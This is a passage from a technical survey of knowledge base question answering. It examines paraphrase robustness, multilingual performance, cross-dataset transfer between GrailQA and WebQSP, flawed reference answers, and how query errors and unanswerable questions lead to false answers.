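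The wordings differ moderately. Gu and colleagues compared pairs of rewordings of the same question and found that the two shared 53% of their combined distinct words and 26% of their combined distinct pairs of adjacent words. Turning one rewording into another took 28 single-character edits on average, for questions about 50 characters long. But the crowd workers all started from a sentence that a graduate student had written, so their wordings may be more alike than those of independent users. In a manual check, 12 of 576 rewordings (2.1%) had a different meaning from the original question, and a model that translates such a rewording correctly will appear inconsistent.

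### Higher accuracy and higher deviation on GraphQuestions

GraphQuestions is a better test of wording. All four questions in the Fresh Air set have the same logical form, including the entity. GraphQuestions also has more wordings per query, about ten on average.

Here Shu and Yu found an apparent conflict between accuracy and consistency. They trained TIARA on additional machine-written questions, a method they call GAIN, before the usual fine-tuning. These are the results on the 2015 copy of Freebase:

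| Model | F1 | Deviation of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TIARA (T5-base) | 41.2 | 0.157 |
| TIARA with GAIN (T5-base) | 49.5 | 0.170 |
| TIARA with GAIN (T5-3B) | 53.0 | 0.200 |

With GAIN, F1 rose by 8.3 points, but the deviation also rose, from 0.157 to 0.170. On GrailQA, F1 rose from 81.9 to 83.5 and the deviation fell from 0.066 to 0.061. Shu and Yu suggest that consistency is harder to improve when the model still gets most of the dataset wrong. They also warn that the gains may not reflect a deeper understanding of language and "could simply render the model more sensitive to specific phrases".

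A simpler explanation follows from the formula. If a model answers a share p of a set correctly and scores 0 on the rest, the deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0 when the model gets every question wrong or every question right, and peaks at 0.5 when it gets half of them right. When accuracy is low, many sets are likely to be entirely wrong, so getting some of their questions right raises the deviation. When accuracy is high, improvement mostly comes from completing sets that were already partly correct, so the deviation falls. This matches the opposite trends on the two datasets.

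The size of the increase is also unremarkable. If the whole gain of 8.3 points came from sets that went from 0, 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 0, 1, about 11% of the sets would have to change, and the average deviation would rise by 0.048, compared with the actual rise of 0.013. So a model could improve on many questions, become worse on none, and still show a larger rise in deviation than Shu and Yu observed.

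Comparing the growth in deviation with the growth in F1 also tests their interpretation, since it shows whether the new successes were more uneven than the old ones. If the deviation had grown in proportion to F1, it would have reached 0.189 with T5-base and 0.202 with T5-3B. The observed values were 0.170 and 0.200, so neither result suggests that the added successes depended more on particular phrases than those TIARA already had. However, going from T5-base to T5-3B raised the deviation by 18% and F1 by only 7%, so the larger model may have gained more on some wordings than on others.

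These calculations don't prove Shu and Yu wrong, because an average deviation can't show whether GAIN helped with some wordings of a question while harming others, or solved part of a set that TIARA had failed entirely. Elsewhere in their paper, Shu and Yu describe a more direct test, whether a model can answer rewordings of questions it has already answered correctly, but their formula doesn't measure this. Counting the sets that are entirely right, mixed and entirely wrong before and after training would come much closer to measuring it.

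Comparing datasets by their deviations is even less reliable. By that measure, TIARA would be more consistent on GraphQuestions (0.157) than at GrailQA's zero-shot level (0.181), even though its F1 is about half as high on GraphQuestions.

### Different names for the same entity

People also use different names for the same thing. A question about Barack Obama may call him "Obama" or "President Obama", and one about the video game Rock Band may call it "RB", but the intended logical form stays the same.

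Gu and colleagues collected such names for GrailQA from FACC1, a dataset that links about 10 billion mentions in web documents to Freebase entities. "Obama" occurs 21 million times as a name for Barack Obama, "barack obama" 5.3 million times and "barack hussein obama" 101,000 times. At least three crowd workers reviewed the candidates for each entity, and Gu and colleagues dropped any name that fewer than 60% of the workers selected. The remaining names include abbreviations such as "FDA", descriptions such as "Her Majesty the Queen" for Elizabeth II, and informal labels such as "Obama vs. Romney" for the 2012 US presidential election.

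These names make entity linking harder. Gu and colleagues report that approximate string matching is enough to find the entity names in WebQuestions. On GrailQA, their BERT-based linker found 77.0% of the entities, and 68.0% of those it returned were correct. Aqqu, a rule-based linker that is highly accurate on WebQuestions, found 77.8%, but only 9.7% of those it returned were correct. When the linker misses a name, as it did with "RB", Ranking has no entity to start from, even if the rest of the question is clear.

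These results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from alternative names, because GrailQA also includes many obscure entities, and ambiguous names such as "Mo" cause errors even when they match the KB exactly. Shu and Yu also measured how closely the text of each question matches the names of its entities in the KB, and GrailQA scored 0.999 out of 1. This seems to conflict with the emphasis on informal names, since the score should be lower if many questions used names like "RB". Perhaps Shu and Yu counted any alternative name listed in the KB as a match, or the program rarely substituted a name that differs much from the official one. A cleaner test would give a model the same question twice, once with the entity's full name and once with a common short form.

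### Questions in other languages

Translation changes the words of a question but should leave its logical form unchanged. Researchers can test this with QALD-9-plus, which has 558 questions that native speakers translated into several languages. The dataset includes queries for two KBs, DBpedia and Wikidata.

Perevalov and Both (2025), in *Text-to-SPARQL Goes Beyond English*, tested mKGQAgent on the Wikidata version in ten languages. In this system, a language model plans the query, looks up entities and relations with a linking tool, writes the query and revises it once after seeing the result. The system also retrieves similar solved questions as examples. Perevalov and Both ran it with four models and compared it with earlier systems, including MST5, which fine-tunes a multilingual version of T5. The table gives F1 scores for mKGQAgent with its best model, GPT-4o, and for MST5.

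| Language | mKGQAgent with GPT-4o | MST5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 54.83 | 41.87 |
| German | 43.08 | 41.26 |
| Bashkir | 40.48 | 18.42 |
| Spanish | 38.28 | not tested |
| Russian | 31.67 | 37.61 |
| Belarusian | 31.56 | 29.07 |
| Ukrainian | 28.54 | 34.67 |
| Lithuanian | 25.54 | 31.15 |
| French | 22.76 | 41.67 |
| Armenian | 9.09 | not tested |

With GPT-4o, the agent scores 12 points lower in German than in English and 23 points lower in Russian. MST5 has a lower English score but loses less than a point in German and about four in Russian, and it beats the agent in French, Russian, Ukrainian and Lithuanian. The question's language therefore affects some systems much less than others, and the system with the best English score may not be the best choice for a multilingual service.

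Some individual scores are hard to believe. GPT-4o does worse in French than in Belarusian, and GPT-3.5 scores slightly higher than GPT-4o in French. In Armenian, the best result (15.07) comes from Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest model in English. These results look more like noise than an effect of the languages, especially since the test set is only part of a small dataset. The prompts may also have contributed, because Perevalov and Both used prompts in the language of the question. Native speakers wrote the English, German and Russian prompts, but the others were machine translations.

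Perevalov and Both conclude that models generally do worse on languages in Cyrillic script than on those in Latin script. This holds for the three weaker models but not for GPT-4o once English is left out. GPT-4o averages 33.1 on the four Cyrillic languages and 32.4 on the four other Latin-script ones.

They also machine-translated German, Russian and Spanish questions into English before giving them to the system. Each pair in the table shows the F1 score for the untranslated questions, then for their English translations. The second column shows the score for the dataset's own English questions.

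| Model | English | German | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.85 | 25.85 → 28.23 | 11.75 → 27.93 | 22.08 → 27.67 |
| GPT-4o | 54.83 | 43.08 → 35.66 | 31.67 → 35.66 | 38.28 → 44.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.77 | 21.86 → 30.95 | 12.92 → 32.97 | 17.96 → 31.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.42 | 19.64 → 17.29 | 5.22 → 17.29 | 5.23 → 9.63 |

Translation helped in ten of the twelve cases, and the gains were largest for Russian. Both exceptions were in German. Translating the German questions lowered GPT-4o's score by 7.4 points, possibly because the model already understood German well enough that the translator's mistakes outweighed any benefit.

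The translated questions also test rewording indirectly, because each should be an English paraphrase of the dataset's own English question. Every model does worse on the translations than on the original English. GPT-4o loses between 11 and 19 points, and Qwen between 9 and 11. Some of this loss must come from translation errors, since a mistranslated name or relation changes the question's meaning, so the losses are better read as an upper limit on the effect of wording than as an estimate of it. The scores also need checking, because GPT-4o's scores for translated German and translated Russian are identical, and so are Llama's, which suggests a copying error in at least one column.

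### Newer models on general questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates wording from other changes more carefully. The study tested 13 models, which answered directly without a KB, on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several rewordings of each question. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for identical meaning. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The models' settings removed random variation from their answers.

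Rewording questions hardly changed average accuracy for many models, but it often changed individual answers. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and 38.4% when scored by its most frequent result across the rewordings of each question. With the rewordings, it no longer correctly answered 11.3% of the questions it had originally got right (about 4.3% of the whole set), but it did correctly answer 7.2% of the others (about 4.4% of the whole set).

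Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording and the share it answers correctly in at least one. These correspond to Gu and colleagues' lower and upper bounds, except that here the entities stay the same. GPT-4.1 answered only 25.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in every wording, so it failed on at least one rewording of about a third of the questions it had answered correctly at first.

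Qwen 2.5 7B gave inconsistent results for 5% of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 30% for GPT-4.1, but its failures were consistent. It answered only 0.4% of the original questions correctly and declined to answer 97%, so there was little room for inconsistency.

Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen 3 32B without extended reasoning answered 65.2% of the original questions correctly and 44.1% correctly in every wording. With extended reasoning, these figures rose to 81.8% and 69.8%, and the gap between them shrank from 21 points to 12.

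Average accuracy can also fall after rewording. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice science questions and found that accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. The models may have done better on the original questions because they had seen them in training. Some of the drop may also come from changes in meaning. The automatic checks covered only features such as length and whether the text had changed, and a manual inspection found rewordings that added or omitted information.

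These rates can't be applied directly to KBQA, because the model doesn't have to recall the fact and the wording also affects the retriever. A KB could make the system more consistent, because different wordings that produce the same query get the same answer, or less consistent, because one wrong relation can change the result. The newest models Faghih and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, date from 2025, so the leading models of 2026 may be more consistent.

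As one remedy, Faghih and colleagues had the model write its own rewordings of a question before answering it. On a sample of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. For GPT-4.1, correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no change in wrong answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because the model attempted many questions it had previously declined.

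## Does a model trained on one dataset work on another?

A new dataset changes both the subjects and the wording of the questions, and it may also change the query language and what annotators count as a correct answer. In the main experiments, researchers trained models on GrailQA, whose questions began as logical forms, and tested them on WebQSP, whose questions began as Google searches. Models from 2021 and 2022 trained on GrailQA reached an F1 of 28.5 to 43 on WebQSP, compared with 79.6 for the best model trained on WebQSP itself.

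### From GrailQA to WebQSP

Gu and colleagues ran the first of these tests with the Ranking model. They supplied oracle entities and converted WebQSP's SPARQL queries into S-expressions so the model could train on them. The table shows F1 for different amounts of WebQSP training data, with and without earlier training on GrailQA.

| WebQSP training data | Without GrailQA | With GrailQA |
|---|---|---|
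| None | 0 | 43 |
| A tenth | 53 | 65 |
| All | 67 | 70 |

GrailQA helps most when WebQSP data is scarce. When trained on GrailQA and a tenth of WebQSP's training set, about 310 questions, the model comes within two points of its score when trained on the whole WebQSP training set without GrailQA. But training on only those 310 questions gives an F1 of 53, ten points more than training on GrailQA's 44,337 questions alone.

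Shu and Yu repeated the test with TIARA. Without fine-tuning on WebQSP, it reached an F1 of 28.5, or 33.5 with oracle entities, and GAIN's synthetic questions added less than a point. They compared these scores, and Ranking's 43, with the 79.6 reached by Pangu, which extends candidate queries step by step and uses a language model to score them. They concluded that these models are not robust on an unseen dataset. Gu and colleagues had presented the same 43 as a sign of GrailQA's quality, because Ranking had seen no WebQSP questions.

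The 37-point gap between Ranking and Pangu overstates the loss from transfer, because Pangu is also a stronger model. Ranking reaches only 70 when it is trained on both datasets, so the lack of WebQSP training accounts for 27 points of the gap. That is still more than the 11 points Ranking loses between familiar and new domains within GrailQA.

### Why did the weaker model transfer better?

Ranking trails TIARA by 20 points on GrailQA's test set but leads it by 14.5 points on WebQSP. Part of that lead comes from Ranking's use of oracle entities, and the lead shrinks to 9.5 points when TIARA has them too. The two groups also ran their tests separately and may have differed in how they treated WebQSP queries that S-expressions cannot express.

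Patidar, Sawhney and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Transfer Learning for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, provide a fairer comparison. They ran both models on the same 500 questions with the same entity linker, which TIARA's developers had trained on GrailQA. They did this for four pairs of datasets, two of which use only selected domains as the target. These are the F1 scores without any training examples from the target:

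| Trained on | Tested on | Ranking | TIARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | WebQSP | 35.9 | 30.0 |
| GrailQA | GraphQuestions | 42.4 | 52.8 |
| WebQSP | GrailQA, technical domains | 21.5 | 30.6 |
| WebQSP | GraphQuestions, popular domains | 21.1 | 37.8 |

Ranking still leads on WebQSP by 5.9 points, although with 500 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points. TIARA is well ahead on the other three pairs. So Ranking is not generally better at transfer, and something about transferring from GrailQA to WebQSP must suit it.

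One possible explanation is that the two datasets treat classes differently. GrailQA's logical forms name a class for the answer, as the Dark Sun query does with "video game designer". Gu and colleagues point out that some datasets don't do this, and WebQSP appears to be one of them. A generator trained on GrailQA would still add a class, and a class that is too narrow removes correct answers. If a question asks for somebody's parents and the model adds the class "politician", the query returns only the parents who were politicians. Ranking largely avoids this mistake because its candidate lists leave out such restrictions, which would have made the lists too long. The difference in classes would also explain why TIARA does better on GraphQuestions, where the queries do name a class, but none of the three groups tested this explanation.

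Training on a different dataset does not always lower scores. TIARA scored 52.8 on GraphQuestions after training on GrailQA, compared with 41.2 when Shu and Yu trained it on GraphQuestions itself. The two tests used different question samples and entity linkers, so the size of the gain is uncertain. It may be partly due to GrailQA's training set, which is almost 19 times as large as that of GraphQuestions and was built in much the same way.

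### How the datasets differ

Shu and Yu attribute the poor transfer mainly to how the datasets were created, and they measured several of the differences between them. The last row of the table compares each dataset only with its own training questions.

| | GrailQA | GraphQuestions | WebQSP | SimpleQuestions-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per question | 63 | 55 | 36 | 42 |
| Relations per logical form | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
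| Similarity of question to entity names | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.985 |
| Similarity of question to relation names | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Questions with an unseen schema item | 54% | 98% | 4% | 49% |

The similarity scores measure overlap in spelling, not meaning. A score of 1 means the whole relation name appears in the question. WebQSP's questions are just over half as long as GrailQA's and share less text with the relation names. Length alone can't explain WebQSP's low similarity, because the questions in SimpleQuestions-Balance are only slightly longer and score 0.78.

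GrailQA's wording follows the KB because its writers could see what they were describing. The graduate students worked from a diagram of the query, and the crowd workers saw the answer and a description of the entity, whose name they had to keep unchanged. WebQSP's questions come from people typing into Google, who had no such guidance. For example, "Where is JaMarcus Russell from?" has the reference answer Mobile, his birthplace, but its wording does not resemble the KB relation people.person.place_of_birth.

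WebQSP also uses relations that GrailQA's training questions lack. Patidar and colleagues find at least one in 55% of their WebQSP test questions, but these new relations account for only a small part of the loss. Judging by its scores on GrailQA, TIARA would reach an F1 of 75 to 81 on a test set with 55% zero-shot questions, which is more than twice what it scores on WebQSP even when it is given oracle entities.

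The query language is one of them. Shu and Yu note that S-expressions cannot express every WebQSP query. GrailQA's version, for example, has no "or" or "not" function. "Who is the president of Peru now?" could need one of these, because the record of a current president may have either no end date or an end date in the future. However, Pangu also writes S-expressions and still reached 79.6, so these queries can lower a model's score by about 20 points at most.

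### What the usual splits test

A high score on WebQSP is weak evidence about other datasets, since only 4% of its test questions contain a schema item absent from its training set. Jiang and Usbeck found the same weakness in much of the field when they checked 25 datasets for i.i.d., compositional and zero-shot test questions. Among the Freebase datasets they could assess, only GrailQA tested the zero-shot level.

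They measured the shares directly for seven datasets that come with queries, copied GrailQA's from the original paper, and relied on the literature for WebQSP and several others. Relying on the literature probably led them to rate GraphQuestions incorrectly as having no zero-shot questions, although almost all its test questions contain an unseen schema item.

Jiang and Usbeck divided existing questions differently instead of collecting new ones. Their program groups questions that use the same set of schema items and moves whole groups into the test set, first for the zero-shot level and then for the compositional level. It draws the i.i.d. questions at random from what remains. They applied it to QALD-9, LC-QuAD and LC-QuAD 2.0. LC-QuAD is a dataset for DBpedia built from templates, and for its successor, LC-QuAD 2.0, they used the Wikidata queries. The table shows the percentages of i.i.d.,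 compositional and zero-shot questions.

| Dataset | Original split | New split |
|---|---|---|
| QALD-9 | 31 / 35 / 34 | 8 / 24 / 68 |
| LC-QuAD | 43 / 56 / 1 | 21 / 65 / 14 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 77 / 16 / 8 | 41 / 33 / 27 |

They conclude that the systems they tested do not generalize well on the new splits, but their LC-QuAD results are mixed. HGNet, which first outlines a query and then fills it in, fell from an F1 of 52.1 to 49.5, while BART, a general text-to-text model, rose from 22.4 to 26.6. HGNet also scored between 49.2 and 50.0 at all three levels on the new split. Either it handles new schema items unusually well, or the new zero-shot questions are not much harder than the rest. Such a split also keeps the same question writers, query language and KB, so it can reproduce only part of what changes between GrailQA and WebQSP.

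### What a few examples from the new dataset change

Annotating a few dozen questions is often affordable when thousands are not. Patidar and colleagues designed FuSIC-KBQA for this situation, with 100 solved questions from the target dataset and a large training set from another. It works in four steps:

1. One or more retrievers, trained on the large dataset and tuned on the 100 examples, propose paths, classes and relations from the KB.
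2. GPT-4 picks the most relevant proposals and ranks them.
3. GPT-4 writes a SPARQL query from these proposals and five solved examples.
4. If the query returns nothing, GPT-4 sees the failed query and tries again, up to four times.

This takes an average of 4.7 GPT-4 calls per question when transferring from GrailQA to WebQSP. The table compares the version that uses both TIARA's and Pangu's retrievers with five other systems. Each cell gives F1 without target examples, then with them. KB-Binder uses GPT-4 to draft a query from solved examples, then matches the draft to names in the KB.

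| System | GrailQA to WebQSP | GrailQA to GraphQuestions | WebQSP to GrailQA, technical domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 35.9 / 34.4 | 42.4 / 44.1 | 21.5 / 33.1 |
| TIARA | 30.0 / 40.6 | 52.8 / 50.1 | 30.6 / 48.2 |
| Pangu | 39.3 / 45.3 | 60.9 / 63.2 | 40.8 / 51.0 |
| KB-Binder with GPT-4 | 39.0 / 55.7 | 45.0 / 35.2 | 33.6 / 68.0 |
| Shu and Yu's prompt with GPT-4 | 31.3 / 53.4 | 53.4 / 52.5 | 42.8 / 61.2 |
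| FuSIC-KBQA | 56.6 / 65.1 | 67.5 / 69.1 | 71.4 / 74.6 |

Examples from WebQSP raise most scores considerably, while examples from GraphQuestions make little difference or lower them. KB-Binder's gain of 17 points on WebQSP comes entirely from the examples in its prompt, since it doesn't train on them. The examples show its model, GPT-4, which relations WebQSP's annotators chose for common phrases and what their queries look like. GraphQuestions has less to copy because its test questions use different logical forms from its training questions, and its style is already close to GrailQA's.

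FuSIC-KBQA is far ahead of the other systems even without target examples. Using only TIARA's retriever, it scored 55.9 on WebQSP when generating SPARQL but 41.2 when generating S-expressions. The same change lowered its GraphQuestions score by 11.0 points, nearly as much as the 14.7-point drop on WebQSP, so GPT-4's greater familiarity with SPARQL probably explains more of the difference than the queries that S-expressions cannot express. The WebQSP score fell to 48.0 without the ranking step and to 53.2 without the retries. These results are from single runs because GPT-4 was too expensive for repeats.

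The last column of the table also suggests that new relations are not the main obstacle. Of the questions from GrailQA's technical domains, 99% need a relation that WebQSP's training set lacks, compared with 55% in the other direction. FuSIC-KBQA nevertheless scored 71.4 on them and only 56.6 on WebQSP. Patidar and colleagues found that when FuSIC-KBQA had target examples, retrieval caused errors on 9.8% of the WebQSP questions but on only 0.4% of the technical ones. Relations seem much easier to find when the question repeats their names, even if they are new to the model.

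Entity linking caused errors on another 17.4% of the WebQSP questions, and the choice of query on 14.4%. All of GPT-4's queries were syntactically correct, so the errors were in their content.

### Failures of the model and differences in convention

A transferred model loses points when it misunderstands a question, and also when it understands the question but answers in a way the new dataset's annotators did not choose. Some of these annotation differences affect only EM, such as when Freebase stores the same link under two names. In the Dark Sun prompt, cvg.cvg_designer.games_designed and the reverse of cvg.computer_videogame.designers both lead from the game to its designer. Ranking's EM was 8 points below its F1 both after transfer (35 and 43) and after training on WebQSP alone (59 and 67), so most of its transfer loss comes from returning answers that differ from the annotators'.

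Answers can still differ because datasets follow different conventions, such as whether to list every correct answer. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the WebQSP question "What was the book written by Charles Darwin?", whose reference answer lists 94 titles. If a model returns only *The Origin of Species*, its precision is 1 but its recall is 1/94, so its F1 is about 0.02. Most people would accept that answer, but it scores nearly the same as a wrong one. A model trained on WebQSP can learn that such questions call for the full list.

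Some failures on WebQSP are clearly the model's, such as linking the wrong entity or missing a relation that the user expressed indirectly. Giving TIARA the correct entities raised its F1 by only 5 points. Ranking gained 22 points from a tenth of WebQSP's training data, and GPT-4 gained a similar amount with Shu and Yu's prompt, so much of the loss can be recovered with relatively little data. These gains don't show how much of the loss came from dataset conventions, because the examples also teach useful matches between phrases and relations. To separate the effect of conventions from real errors, people would have to judge a transferred model's answers without looking at the reference answers.

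### Wrong reference answers

Some reference answers are simply wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets, with two annotators for each question, and judged 57% of the answers correct on average. For the datasets used here, the results were:

| Dataset | Questions checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30% |
| GraphQuestions | 60 | 70% |

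The samples are small, so the margin of error is about 10 points for WebQSP and 12 for the other two. The origin of the GrailQA figure is also unclear. According to the audit, its sample came from a set of 13,231 questions, which is the size of GrailQA's test set, but Shu and Yu say that the reference annotations for that set are not public.

The 30% for GrailQA is not directly comparable to the 5.6% error rate that Gu and colleagues found in their data. Gu and colleagues checked whether the question and its rewordings matched the logical form, while Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with the real world. For "What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene?", GrailQA's only answer is *Darwinius masillae*. The audit calls this incomplete because many other fossils date from then. But if Freebase lists only this one, a model that writes the correct query will return it and get full marks.

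The same applies to many outdated answers. WebQSP names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. This penalizes a language model that answers from memory or the web, but a KBQA system that queries an old copy of Freebase can still match the reference answer. The audit judged 52% of WebQSP's answers correct, yet Pangu reaches an F1 of 79.6 on the dataset, so models evidently reproduce many of the flawed answers.

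Other errors also affect a transferred model. For "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?", WebQSP's answer is 2005, so a model that answers with a place scores 0. If such errors are random, they lower every model's score by about the same proportion. If a share e of the reference answers is impossible to match, a model that would score F on a clean dataset scores about (1 − e)F, whether or not it was trained on WebQSP. The transferred Ranking model would still reach about 61% of its fully trained score (43/70). Systematic errors hurt a transferred model more, because only a model trained on WebQSP can learn to repeat them. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how their findings affect transfer, so the size of this effect is unknown.

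Researchers still use these datasets. *KG-Guard* (2026), which presents a method for detecting false answers, uses WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, a harder dataset that adds conditions to WebQSP's queries. Zhang and colleagues judged 49% of the answers in ComplexWebQuestions to be correct. They offer KGQAGen-10k, a set of 10,787 machine-written questions about Wikidata, as an alternative. A program runs each question's query and discards the question if the result does not match the proposed answer. In a manual check, 289 of 300 answers were correct.

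### Moving to another knowledge base

GrailQA and WebQSP both use Freebase. Moving to a different KB also changes the relation names, sometimes to unreadable codes. For example, a Wikidata query that counts the countries of North America uses the relations P31 and P30, whose labels are "instance of" and "continent". A model that has learned to match questions with names such as people.person.place_of_birth cannot match questions with these codes unless it also sees the labels.

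Patidar and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of transfer with 70 real questions they collected from students about the Microsoft Academic Graph, a KB of scholarly publications. They used five questions as examples and 65 as the test set. TIARA, trained on GrailQA, reached an F1 of 5.7, Shu and Yu's prompt with GPT-4 reached 13.8, and FuSIC-KBQA reached 45.6. The ranking is clear despite the small sample. However, this KB's whole schema fits into one prompt, so FuSIC-KBQA did not need a retriever. It could not work this way with Freebase, which has thousands of relations.

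In program transfer, an earlier approach described by Patidar and colleagues, a model trained on a large labelled dataset first writes a partial program that does not depend on any KB. A second stage fills in the names from the new KB, and learns to do this from a large number of unlabelled target questions, meaning questions without queries. This suits a service that already has many users' questions but no annotators. A new service that has no user questions either may find it easier to obtain a few dozen solved examples.

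Researchers have also converted datasets to other knowledge bases, for example by matching SimpleQuestions to facts in DBpedia. This conversion introduces errors. Zhang and colleagues judged only 43% of 60 answers in the DBpedia version correct, and they warn that moving a dataset from Freebase to Wikidata creates mismatches between entities. A low score on a converted dataset may therefore come from conversion errors as well as from the model.

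A new KB may also lack the fact a user asks for. FuSIC-KBQA treats an empty result as a mistake and has GPT-4 rewrite the query, which only makes sense if an answer exists. *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (2024) extends the method to target datasets that include unanswerable questions. An empty result can be correct for these questions, and a system that keeps rewriting the query until it returns something may give a false answer.

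## How do these failures lead to false answers in practice?

GPT-3 answered "Germany" when asked which European country has the largest population, but the correct answer is Russia. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less with Few-Shot Sequence-to-Sequence Semantic Parsing* to explain why they prefer querying a KB. A language model that answers from memory sounds equally certain whether it is right or wrong. The usual reason for expecting KBQA to hallucinate less is that its answers come from stored facts and a user can inspect the query that produced them.

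However, this protection fails when the query does not match the question. On unseen domains, TIARA's exact match was 68.0, so about a third of its logical forms were not equivalent to the reference. People might notice the mismatch if they read the query, but probably not if they see only a list of names.

### Visible and invisible errors

The easiest error to notice is a query that uses a nonexistent relation. In *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022) deleted parts of Freebase and examined the queries that models then generated. After they removed cricket_tournament_event.tournament, RnG-KBQA generated a query with a made-up relation, cricket_tournament_event.championship. No fact uses that relation, so the query returns nothing.

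Even this error can stay hidden. For a counting question, SPARQL counts the empty set and returns 0, which looks like an answer. When a query fails, RnG-KBQA falls back to a top-ranked candidate or the logical form of a similar training question, so the user gets an answer to a different question. ReTraCk falls back to an empty logical form, which is safer.

Constrained decoding prevents made-up names, but a model can still choose a real relation that is wrong for the question. One question was "Which ac power plug standard can handle more than 50 Hz?" With the frequency relation deleted, ReTraCk used power_plug_standard.rated_voltage, so its query compared voltages with 50. Another question asked which football leagues share a league system with the Highland Football League. The full KB gives seven. Without the necessary relation, a model's query looked for leagues that play the same sport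 and returned 152, including only one of the original seven. A user would see a long list of real football leagues, but the answer's F1 is 2/(152 + 7), or about 0.01.

A question can also need a fact that the KB lacks. *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* illustrates this with "Which book was illustrated by Quentin Blake?" and a few toy KBs. If the KB has an illustrator relation but it links no book to Blake, the correct query returns nothing (data-level unanswerability). If the KB has no illustrator relation, no correct query exists (schema-level unanswerability). In both cases, a system that must return a result can switch to the writer relation and return *Snuff*, which the toy KB lists as written by Blake.

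The usual datasets encourage this kind of substitution. GrailQA and WebQSP contain only answerable questions, so a system is never penalized for rejecting an empty result. *RetinaQA* (Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam, 2024) compares models on these datasets by having each one output the highest-ranked logical form that returns a result. Sometimes the reference query is itself a substitute. Xu and colleagues moved WebQSP to Wikidata to create WikiWebQuestions. Wikidata had no residence for Patrick Henry, so their reference query for "where did Patrick Henry live?" retrieves his place of birth. Their model queried his residence, got no result, and was marked wrong.

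Missing facts can also shorten a list without any sign that answers were lost. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) adopts the open-world assumption, under which every stored fact is true but some true facts are missing. An answer may therefore exist even when the result is empty, and a list of five leagues may be incomplete. Patidar and colleagues removed the lost answers from their reference lists, so a model gets full marks for the shortened list. This is fair to the model, but the score doesn't reflect the answers the user is missing.

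### What GPT-3.5 copied from its prompt

In a 2023 analysis, Shu and Yu compared the queries GPT-3.5-turbo predicted on GrailQA with its prompts, which contained retrieved schema items and ready-made logical forms. The model had copied 79.62% of its predictions directly from the prompt, and these averaged an F1 of 86.19. The rest, which it had composed itself, averaged 30.29.

The two groups give an overall F1 of 74.8 when weighted by their shares. The copied predictions contribute 68.6 of those points, so most of the score comes from the retriever. TIARA's top-ranked ready-made form, used without any generator, scores 72.9 on the same questions. At the zero-shot level, it does slightly better than GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 used a retriever trained on additional synthetic questions.

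Shu and Yu conclude that GPT-3.5 cannot be accurately grounded in the KB when it does not copy. They attribute this to the difference between the ordinary text it was trained on and the structured context in the prompt. The 56-point gap is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two groups contain different questions. GPT-3.5 probably composed its own query mostly when no form in the prompt fitted, and those questions are likely to be harder for any model. A better test would be to repeat the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered by copying, with the right form removed from the prompt.

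Copied predictions can be incorrectly grounded too. GPT-3.5 fell 25.2 points short of a perfect F1, and 11.0 of those points were lost on copied predictions. These errors are probably harder to notice, since a copied form follows a path that exists in the KB and will usually return something. The analysis can't show how often the composed queries gave false answers, because an F1 of 0 can mean either a false answer or no answer.

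### Teaching a model to abstain

Patidar and colleagues built GrailQAbility to measure what models do when the KB can't answer. They started with GrailQA's public questions and deleted parts of Freebase in four rounds:

1. They deleted classes, along with the relations attached to them and any entities that belonged to no other class.
2. They deleted relations and all facts that used them.
3. They deleted entities and the facts about them.
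4. They deleted individual facts.

The program deleted less popular items more often, because a real KB is more likely to lack them. It marked a question as unanswerable only when no path to any of its answers remained. Each round of deletion made about 8.25% of the dataset's 50,507 questions unanswerable, for a total of 33%.

A model can abstain correctly in two ways. If the knowledge base lacks a class, a relation or an entity named in the question, the model should output NK ("no knowledge") instead of a logical form. If only facts or other entities are missing, it should still write the correct logical form, which returns NA ("no answer").

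Patidar and colleagues adapted existing models by adding unanswerable questions, labelled with the correct outputs, to the training data. They also used the model's scores for its entity link and logical form as estimates of confidence, so that the system outputs NK when either score falls below a threshold tuned on validation questions.

For an unanswerable question, the regular F1 is 1 if the system gives no answer and 0 if it gives one. Subtracting the average from 100 therefore yields the share of unanswerable questions that received an answer anyway. These are the results for TIARA:

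| Training questions | Threshold | F1 on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions that got an answer | EM on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable only | No | 82.8 | 41.0% | 9.0 |
| Answerable only | Yes | 76.8 | 29.2% | 41.8 |
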